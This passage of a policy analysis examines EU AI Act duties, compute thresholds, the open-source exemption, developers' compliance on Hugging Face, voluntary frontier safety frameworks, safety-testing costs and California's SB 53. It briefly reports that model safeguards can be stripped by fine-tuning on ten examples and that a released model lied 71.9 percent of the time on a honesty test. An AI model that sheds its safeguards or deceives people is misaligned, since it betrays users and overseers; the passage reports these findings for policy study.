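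Reaching the threshold of 10^23 FLOP is also expensive. It takes about 56,000 chip-hours at the speed and utilization the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, or roughly 110,000 euros at an assumed price of 2 euros per chip-hour. Anyone who trains a covered model from scratch therefore needs a lot of computing power, though a university or sponsor may donate it.

### Modifying someone else's model

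Small developers often fine-tune, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. The European Commission treats the person who does this as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. The Commission expects that few modifiers currently exceed the threshold.

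The one-third rule spares hobbyists, but it also misses some changes that matter for safety. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power, and cites Qi and colleagues (2024), who did it with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, and a developer who relied on the figure would have no warning.

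### The open-source exemption

A provider of a general-purpose model can still avoid some of the Act's duties by releasing the model as open source, if it meets three conditions set by the European Commission. The exemption removes the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to write documentation for companies that build on the model, and, for providers outside the EU, to appoint a representative inside it. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about its data.

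- **Licence.** Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, and so does a clause requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users. The developer may require credit, and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights if the restriction is proportionate.
- **Money.** The developer may not charge for access. Charging businesses while academics use the model free counts as charging, as does offering it only on a website that carries paid advertising. Optional paid support is fine.
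- **Publication.** The parameters must be public, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

None of this helps a model with systemic risk, whose provider has every duty whatever the licence.

The table applies these rules to three invented developers. The hobbyist fine-tunes the same kind of model that the ten-person company trains from scratch.

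| | Hobbyist's fine-tune | Ten-person company | Large open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion (someone else's model) | 8 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 150 million | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^18 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Relevant line | 2.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^25 |
| Duties as a model provider | None | Copyright policy and data summary; documentation too if the licence is not open | All of them, plus risk evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

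The hobbyist would need about 33,000 times as much computing to become a provider. The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobby may not count as one, although giving a model away doesn't by itself make the activity noncommercial. Other parts of the Act could still apply. For example, if the hobbyist turns the model into a public chatbot, users should know that they are talking to a machine.

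The company's duties depend on how it makes money. If it releases the model under an open licence and sells optional support, it has two duties. If it gives the model to researchers but charges businesses, it loses the exemption and must also write the documentation. The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, but EU law defines these as firms with fewer than ten staff, and this company is slightly too large. Under the same assumptions as before, its training run cost about 800,000 euros, so the 30,000 euros of administrative work assumed earlier would add less than 4 percent.

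A large developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model's training compute will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept its safeguards as grounds for that argument.

### What developers write about the Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied how developers on Hugging Face respond to the Act. They collected about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces, a million discussion threads and over 70 million commit messages (the notes developers attach to changes), and searched them for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two people read and classified every match. They discarded more than half, mostly because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

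After filtering, 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits remained. About one Hugging Face card in 3,000 mentioned the EU AI Act, even though its duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year and fines had been possible for a month.

Four-fifths of the cards that mention the Act contain a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners claim that their model complies, some pass the responsibility to whoever uses it, and some classify their own system, for instance as possibly high-risk. Owners rarely explain how they comply, so readers can't check their claims. Most of the remaining cards belong to tools and datasets about the Act itself, such as chatbots that answer questions about it.

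Nine cards state that the Act, or part of it, doesn't apply. One owner wrote that the Act's threshold for general-purpose models was 10^23 FLOP and that the model fell below it. That threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the owner may well be right about the model duties for a slightly wrong reason. A model outside the definition can still have duties that arise from how people use it. Another owner labeled a repository "uncertified", saying that no authority yet existed to certify it. Mistakes like these show that some developers are unsure of the Act's scope, but we can't tell how many from nine cards.

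Other users do little policing in the discussions. Users allege a violation in fifteen threads, but one person opened ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three threads.

In one discussion, Stability AI explained that it had retired two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, to tidy up its range and to "get ahead of" the Act's requirements. The models date from 2022, so the company had until August 2027 to meet the duties for general-purpose models. The decision rule predicts that a developer will withdraw an old model that earns almost nothing. But because Stability AI gave two reasons, the Act may only have hastened a decision it would have made anyway. Stability AI is also a well-known company, so its case is weak evidence of how hobbyists respond.

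Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that failing to mention the Act on a card doesn't prove a breach. A developer might publish a copyright policy or a training-data summary without naming the law, or handle compliance on another website. They also counted only English text and could not examine private or access-restricted repositories. They suspect that some owners rely on the open-source exemption, and point out that uploading a model to Hugging Face isn't enough to qualify for it.

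The share of all models on the site whose cards mention the Act should also be read with caution, because the Act places no duties on the owners of most of those models. The 1,012 model cards that mention the Act outnumber the models that Epoch AI thought might exceed 10^23 FLOP, so many owners who mention it probably didn't need to. The share of covered models whose owners have done what the Act requires would be more informative, but the study doesn't measure it.

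### Missing documentation

Other studies of Hugging Face find that documentation is often missing or incomplete. Among the studies that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards and found that fewer than half of models had one. Yang and colleagues (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards and found documentation for 86 percent of the 100 most downloaded datasets but only 7.9 percent of those with no downloads. Kapitsaki (2026) found that 3.47 percent of 11,682 popular dataset cards described where the data came from. Stalnaker and colleagues (2026) found that 37.8 percent of models declared a licence in machine-readable form. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes a larger survey of 159,000 models, 14 percent of which disclosed their training data.

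Some of these studies use a standard that most of the developers don't have to meet. For example, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored 100 Hugging Face model cards partly against the Act's Annex IV, which lists the documentation for high-risk systems. The cards usually contained technical details but little about safety. Developers evidently share no template, since those 100 cards and the documents of five leading commercial models used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

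The licence figures bear more directly on the Act, because the exemption depends on the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a large audit of licences, reports that 15 leading organizations on the site had labeled 462 of the audited items with permissive licences such as MIT or Apache, but only 7 of those included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. This doesn't show that the companies would lose the exemption, because the Commission may accept a clear label without the licence file. But adding the file takes minutes, and both companies can afford it. Much of the missing paperwork on Hugging Face therefore looks like habit, and a hobbyist's empty card is weak evidence that the hobbyist couldn't afford to fill it in.

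### Escaping the rules without breaking them

Some developers may avoid the Act on purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. The paper sorts avoision by what the firm is trying to escape. In this reference, avoision counts as a kind of avoidance because it is lawful.

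A firm may try to leave the Act's scope, for example by putting a person between the AI system and the customer and arguing that the person made the decision. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers instead used radiation and chemicals to create mutations, which gave them similar crops that the rules did not cover.

A firm may also stretch an exemption. It might describe commercial work as scientific research, much as Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption to whaling rules. It might also practice what critics call open-washing, by calling a model open source while withholding important parts of it, or by releasing an open model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run.

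A firm may accept that the Act applies but aim for a lighter category. It could keep a model below 10^25 FLOP by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. It could choose tests on which its model looks weak. A company adapting a high-risk system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and argue that it had made no substantial modification.

Yew and colleagues present most of these as predictions, with precedents from other fields, because little avoidance of the new law had been found when they wrote. The European Commission's guidelines appeared the following month and made open-washing harder by specifying the licence conditions. Distillation remained a way to avoid the law, because the guidelines do not require a developer to count the compute that went into the larger model. They also allow a 30 percent margin of error in estimates,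 so a developer close to a threshold may be able to report a figure below it.

A hobbyist has little to gain from keeping training compute below 10^23 FLOP because the model rules already don't apply to them. The ten-person company has more reason to try. If it had trained its model on 2 trillion tokens, it would have used 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be a sign that companies were limiting compute to stay under it, but the Hugging Face study didn't collect data on training compute, so it can't show whether they are.

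### When a rule makes developers open their models

Europe's exemption could also encourage developers to release models openly. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat this as a game between a "generalist" who builds a base model and a "specialist" who fine-tunes it. The generalist chooses how open the model will be, from 0 to 1. The regulator sets the openness θ that qualifies for the exemption and a cost p for any less open model. Qiu and colleagues call p a penalty, but for the AI Act it is closer to the compliance cost that the exemption removes.

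The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough to qualify when

p = θ × (α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁)

Here α₀ is the base model's performance and α₁ its performance after fine-tuning. A generalist that opens its model has to document and release it, which takes more work as α₀ grows, and gives up the share δ of revenue that it could have earned by charging for access. It also gains reputation, ε, and saves hosting costs, c. If p is below the right-hand side, the generalist keeps the model closed.

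With α₀ and α₁ both equal to 1, θ at 0.5, ε at 0.15 and c at 0.01, a developer that would keep 90 percent of the revenue opens its model only if p exceeds 0.87, while one with no revenue to lose does so once p exceeds 0.42. The exemption therefore gives developers who earn least from keeping a model closed the strongest incentive to open it.

Qiu and colleagues find that an ambitious standard can backfire. If the standard θ is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist stays closed and absorbs the cost, which helps nobody. If both θ and the penalty are extreme, the generalist withdraws the model. A moderate rule can leave both players better off when the base model is weak, because the specialist improves it and increases the revenue they share. When the base model is strong, the rule mostly shifts money from the generalist to the specialist.

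The game uses chosen values rather than estimates from company accounts, and it leaves out safety risks and competition between several generalists. Still, it suggests that Europe's exemption plays a modest role. Hobbyists publish their parameters regardless of the exemption, and it is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to do so, because the documentation it saves is worth little next to the revenue from a successful closed model.

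### Why so few small developers mention the Act

Most developers on Hugging Face have no duties as model providers under the Act, usually because their models are too small or their changes to existing models are too slight, so they don't need the open-source exemption. Claims that millions of small developers are breaking the Act because they can't afford to comply are wrong about both the law and the costs.

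Among the small developers that do have duties, ignorance and uncertainty about scope are the most plausible explanations for non-compliance. To learn which rules apply, a developer has to know about a non-binding guideline, estimate training compute and check a licence against several conditions. The vague statements on the model cards fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence, because a search for the Act's name misses developers who have never heard of it.

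Cost could still matter for small companies that charge for their models. They lose the exemption and, unlike the small open projects that wrote the best training-data summaries, they may have private or scraped data they'd rather not describe.

Some open-weight developers may have no reason to comply. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) points out in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that developers decide for themselves whether they count as open source, and that regulators have little means of checking. Companies based outside Europe can also leave fines unpaid, as the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI did with about 100 million euros in European data-protection penalties. The paper's main examples are DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba) and Kimi (Moonshot), none of which comes from a small developer. DeepSeek has since published a training-data summary, so even a developer far from Europe may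 comply.

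## Voluntary safety frameworks and the price of safety testing

The duties described so far are mostly paperwork. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes specialists and months of work, so if cost stops companies from following safety rules, the effect should be visible in this kind of testing. The best comparison comes from a promise made by twenty organizations, from Amazon to small start-ups. Sixteen of them signed it at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

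### The Seoul promise

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company sets danger thresholds, explains how it will test for them, and commits to a response if a model crosses one. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

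The companies also pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below their thresholds, as quoted in the 2025 paper *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organizations had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

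No government could fine a company for breaking the pledge, so the only reason to keep it was the benefit of complying (B in the decision rule).

### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the Paris summit, it listed twelve signatories with a framework and six without. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

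The table sorts the twenty developers by size. An asterisk marks those for whom downloadable models were a main product in early 2025. Both classifications are rough. The developers are American unless the table names another country.

| Size in early 2025 | Safety framework | Another document | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology giants | Amazon, Google, Meta\*, Microsoft\*, NVIDIA\* | IBM\*, Samsung (South Korea) | None |
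| Other large companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Naver (South Korea), G42\* (UAE) | None | None |
| Start-ups and research institutes | Cohere\* (Canada), Magic | None | Inflection AI, Mistral\* (France), Technology Innovation Institute\* (UAE), 01.AI\*, MiniMax\*, Zhipu\* (all China) |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Magic and Naver published their safety frameworks before 2025. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that over half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, most of them in the days around the Paris summit. xAI published a document in time for the February deadline, but it consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the fuller version came out in August, six months late. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises.

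Publishing on time also didn't mean a company had kept all its promises. In February 2025 the Midas Project found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, had missed some part of the pledge, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

No other company seems to have joined the twelve in the rest of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December, covers the same companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework.

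Small developers published safety frameworks much less often than large ones. All twelve large companies published something, and ten published a framework, but only two of the eight smaller organizations published one. Openness mattered less: among the large companies, four of the five open-weight developers and six of the seven closed ones published a framework. Most developers without a framework are small, open-weight and based outside the United States, so twenty cases can't fully separate the effects of these traits.

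This is the strongest support so far for the common view that small developers fail to comply. It is less clear that cost is the reason.

A framework is a fairly short document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed just over 100 pages for all twelve companies, or about nine pages each. Since August 2025, developers have been able to copy a free example that METR (2025) wrote for a hypothetical company and released into the public domain. Four months later, there were still twelve frameworks. If drafting had been the main obstacle, the template should have helped at least one of the six companies without one.

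Zhipu also grew large enough to afford a nine-page document. On 29 May 2026 its market value briefly passed 880 billion Hong Kong dollars, or about 112 billion US dollars, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). Its shares then fell 45 percent in two weeks, leaving it worth about 60 billion US dollars. In September, DIGITIMES reported that the company planned to raise another 5 billion dollars and aimed for 3 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year.

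The other absences have more specific explanations. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection AI's staff two months before the Seoul summit, so Inflection was leaving the race to build the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders have repeatedly played down the risks that frameworks address, so Mistral may disagree with the idea, like Kagan and Scholz's "political citizen". The institute's reviewers criticized Zhipu for leaving safety entirely to government guidance, and a company that sees the Chinese government as its regulator gains little from a pledge to the British and South Korean governments.

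Reputation may explain better than money which developers keep voluntary safety commitments. Large companies that sell to governments and answer to shareholders have a lot to gain from keeping a public promise to ministers, while a small start-up may have little to gain, like the marginal suppliers in the Korean War steel trade.

Cost could still matter. A framework is cheap to write, but it commits the developer to run tests, and a developer that couldn't pay for them might sensibly avoid making that commitment.

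### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from safety practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. Scores range from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (exemplary), and a phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent on these groups, for an average of 34.

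METR took a simpler approach and recorded which of nine common elements each framework contains. The elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's parameters, and conditions for halting development. The table totals METR's findings for each company.

| Company | SaferAI score | METR elements, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 9 |
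| Meta | 21% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 4 |

The two start-ups are near the bottom of SaferAI's ranking, but company size does not predict the other scores well. Anthropic and OpenAI scored far higher than Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, though they were much smaller. Magic's framework has more of METR's elements than NVIDIA's, although NVIDIA is one of the most valuable companies in the world. NVIDIA's framework has no capability thresholds, which are the core of what the signatories promised.

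All the scores are low. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues concede that the standard is ambitious for a young industry. They graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to discount G42's third place.

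The Future of Life Institute used a broader method and ranked the top companies similarly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Zhipu and Alibaba had published no framework but each got a D-, largely because the reviewers gave them credit for China's regulations. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

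The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its graders share that concern. Mistral told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to fine-tune a model and which controls to add. This objection has some force for indicators such as protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which no developer can enforce once people have downloaded the model. But it doesn't explain the lack of a framework, because Meta published one while giving away its Llama models.

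### Promises broken or withdrawn

The companies that published frameworks have since broken or weakened some of their promises, and most of the examples involve rich developers. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. xAI may have deliberately kept the score just under the limit, though a single score could easily fall there by chance.

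Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run more. OpenAI has faced a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies argued that their rules did not cover the model in question. If they were right, they avoided the rules, and if not, they defied them.

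Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It openly changed this commitment in a new version of the policy, dated 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that the level of risk depends on all developers and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

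The safeguards had been affordable. Anthropic reported that its stricter standard for more dangerous models, which it had applied since May 2025, had proved feasible. The delay was the expensive part of the promise. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at close to 20 billion dollars a year in early 2026. If a three-month pause cost the company only 5 percent of one quarter's revenue, it would lose 250 million dollars, more than 200 times the estimate below for testing a frontier model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created great pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think the company had given in.

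The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on labeling AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU also introduced a voluntary scheme, but backed it with a law. The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, or they have to show compliance some other way.

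The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these providers must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model in the EU or significantly updating one. CSET thinks the chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies signed the code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Small developers signed too, including Pleias and Bria AI, whose training-data summaries were among the best. Signing costs them little because the safety chapter does not apply to companies whose models pose no systemic risk.

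xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. This is a strange choice for a company trying to save money, because the chapter it accepted requires the most work. The chapters it rejected require mainly documents and a copyright policy, and they expose a developer's handling of data to outsiders. Proprietary cost explains xAI's choice much better than administrative cost does.

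Meta refused the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta could easily have paid for the work, and the European Commission lists it among the companies that back a separate code on labeling AI-generated content. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have taken no public position on the Code for general-purpose AI, according to the Future of Life Institute.

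Whether a company signed was a poor predictor of what it did next. Meta, which did not sign, has published a training-data summary for every model that the AI Accountability Lab thinks needs one, while IBM, which signed, has published none.

### What testing costs

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety tests. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict early draft of the AI Act, using interviews with AI companies and evaluators and prices from other regulated industries. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to prefer a low estimate, but several of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, raise the estimate.

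It assumed that a model trained with 10^24 operations needs five extra people for three months. Three are legal and operations staff, and two are professional red-teamers, who try to make a model do dangerous things:

3 × €200,000 × ¼ + 2 × €424,906 × ¼ ≈ €362,500

The red-teamers account for about 212,000 euros of this. An outside evaluation adds 101,162 euros, including a second attempt in case the model fails the first. The evaluation figure is a guess based on audits in industries such as cars and medical devices, because academics and nonprofits did most outside evaluations of AI models and did not charge market prices.

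The Future Society also assumed that in-house testing takes a third longer each time training compute grows tenfold. The table excludes paperwork, which The Future Society priced separately. The last two columns compare these costs with two measures of the model's cost. Total investment is The Future Society's figure and includes buying the chips and a year's salaries. The cost of the training run assumes 56,000 chip-hours per 10^23 operations and 2 euros per chip-hour, as in the previous section.

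| Training compute | In-house tests | Outside evaluation | Total | Share of total investment | Share of training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €464,000 | 0.8% | 41% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €621,000 | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €1,054,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |

For the 10^26 model, for example, the training run costs 1,000 × 56,000 × €2, or €112 million, and €1.054 million is 0.9 percent of that. Dividing by investment instead of the cost of the training run changes the percentage by a factor of about 20 at 10^25 and above, and by more than 50 at 10^24. Investment is the better measure for a company that buys its own chips and keeps them for the next model. For a small developer that rents computing time, the cost of the training run is closer to what it pays.

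Both measures show the same trend. Training compute rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, while the cost of testing only a little more than doubles.

The ten-person company in the previous section trained its open-weight model with 7.2 × 10^23 operations, at a cost of about 806,000 euros. The tests in the top row would cost it 464,000 euros, or 58 percent of what it spent on training. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open-weight model, falls between the first two rows. Its developer reported direct costs of less than 6 million dollars, so tests costing about half a million dollars would add at least 8 percent. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that the reported figure leaves out the cost of another model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. Including that cost would make the share smaller.

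The Future Society's estimate has no separate price for human uplift studies, in which researchers give two groups of people the same dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, and let only one group use the model. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps. As a hypothetical example, paying 100 biologists 1,000 euros a day for two days would cost 200,000 euros, not counting staff time. That is 0.2 percent of the cost of the 10^26 training run and 25 percent of the cost of the ten-person company's.

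The price of an uplift study depends on the number of participants and the difficulty of the task, so it is about the same for a model of any size. The costs of legal review and of writing questions about dangerous biology are also roughly fixed, and a developer can reuse the questions for its next model. Part of the cost of an outside evaluation is fixed too. Other costs rise with a model's size or capability. A larger model costs more to run, which adds up when testers let it work for hours on a hacking task, and a more capable model needs harder tests and more time from red-teamers.

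For a developer training a model with about 10^24 operations, a full set of tests could cost a large part of what it spent on training, as the common view holds. But the AI Act normally requires these tests only above 10^25 operations, where the training run alone costs at least 11 million euros and the tests add about 5 percent. That is a burden, but a developer with that much to spend on computing could bear it.

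Safety testing will take up a larger share of training costs if computing gets cheaper and the salaries of safety specialists don't fall with it. If the price of a chip-hour halved, the tests at 10^25 operations would cost 11 percent of the training run, and smaller companies could afford models above the threshold. Casper and colleagues warn that when laws set thresholds by development cost, spending on safety tests could push a developer over the line, so they propose excluding it.

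These prices date from 2023. Testing has become harder since then because models can now work alone on long tasks, which requires more elaborate tests than GPT-4 did. If testing actually costs ten times The Future Society's estimate, a developer with a 10^26 model would pay about 9 percent of what it spent on training, while the ten-person company would pay nearly six times what it spent on training.

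## California's frontier AI law: two tiers and a wide exemption

According to The Future Society's figures, safety tests for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train cost less than 1 percent as much as the training run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold. Developers below it have no duties under the law, and those above it have only light ones unless their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Almost any developer that could plausibly say it can't afford to comply therefore has light duties or none, so inability to pay is unlikely to explain violations.

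### Who has which duties

The enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a rich company can't avoid the "large" category by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

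| | Up to 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | None | Seven basic facts | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Published safety framework | None | None | Required, and the developer must follow it |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Voluntary | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
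| Risks from models used inside the company | None | None | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine | None | None | $1 million per violation |

The seven facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on using it. Most developers already put these on a model card, which the state accepts as the report. A developer in this middle group can skip even this report without risking a fine, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Its expected penalty in the decision rule is zero, as it was for every developer during the first year of Europe's training-data rule.

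A large developer has to write a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them, reduces risks and protects its model's parameters from theft. The company, not the state, chooses the thresholds and tests. It has to follow its framework but may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law thus makes the voluntary promises of the Seoul summit enforceable, at least against the largest companies.

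### How cost arguments shaped the law

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over 100 million dollars of computing to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of its training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 10 percent is about 11 million euros for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

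OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He worried about innovation and objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to study the question.

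The first versions of SB 53 set their threshold by compute alone and included a finding that the 10^26 line "captures only highly resourced developers" who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. In July 2025 Wiener nevertheless agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, and the finding was removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, explains that the change was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Wiener also accepted annual audits by independent firms, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

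Both provisions changed within two months. According to the same committee's analysis for a September hearing, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropping the audits, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, which became important the following summer. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry.

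The higher revenue line is hard to justify by compliance cost. The Future Society's full set of tests for a 10^26 model costs about 1 million euros, roughly 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the old line and 0.2 percent for one just below the new line. SB 53 doesn't require these particular tests, so the true cost may be lower. Any company in this range would also have just spent more than 100 million euros on a single training run. Revenue is a poor measure of what such a company can pay, because a start-up with 2 billion dollars from investors and no product yet belongs to the middle group.

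The change may not have affected anyone at first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both companies have revenue well over 500 million dollars, so by that count the middle group was empty. The count is surely too low, since developers rarely publish their training compute. The list omits Anthropic, which told the legislature that the bill would cover developers like itself.

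The argument for dropping the audits was a little better, because there were few qualified auditors in 2025. But the audits weren't due to start until 2030, which already addressed that problem. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost 410,000 euros, less than a tenth of a percent of revenue for any company above the final law's revenue threshold. This is only a rough guide to the price of an audit, because checking whether a company follows its own framework differs from evaluating a model.

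### Compute, training cost or revenue

Compute has a practical advantage over the other thresholds because developers can estimate it before training begins. The Working Group thought compute works best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. It is less useful as a measure of danger because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

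A threshold based on training cost more closely reflects a developer's ability to pay. SB 1047 had one, as did an early version of New York's law. A Michigan bill would apply to developers that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on all their models in the past year. CSIS thinks the lower figure is aimed at DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. But developers have a lot of freedom in deciding which experiments to count, as the doubts about DeepSeek's reported costs show.

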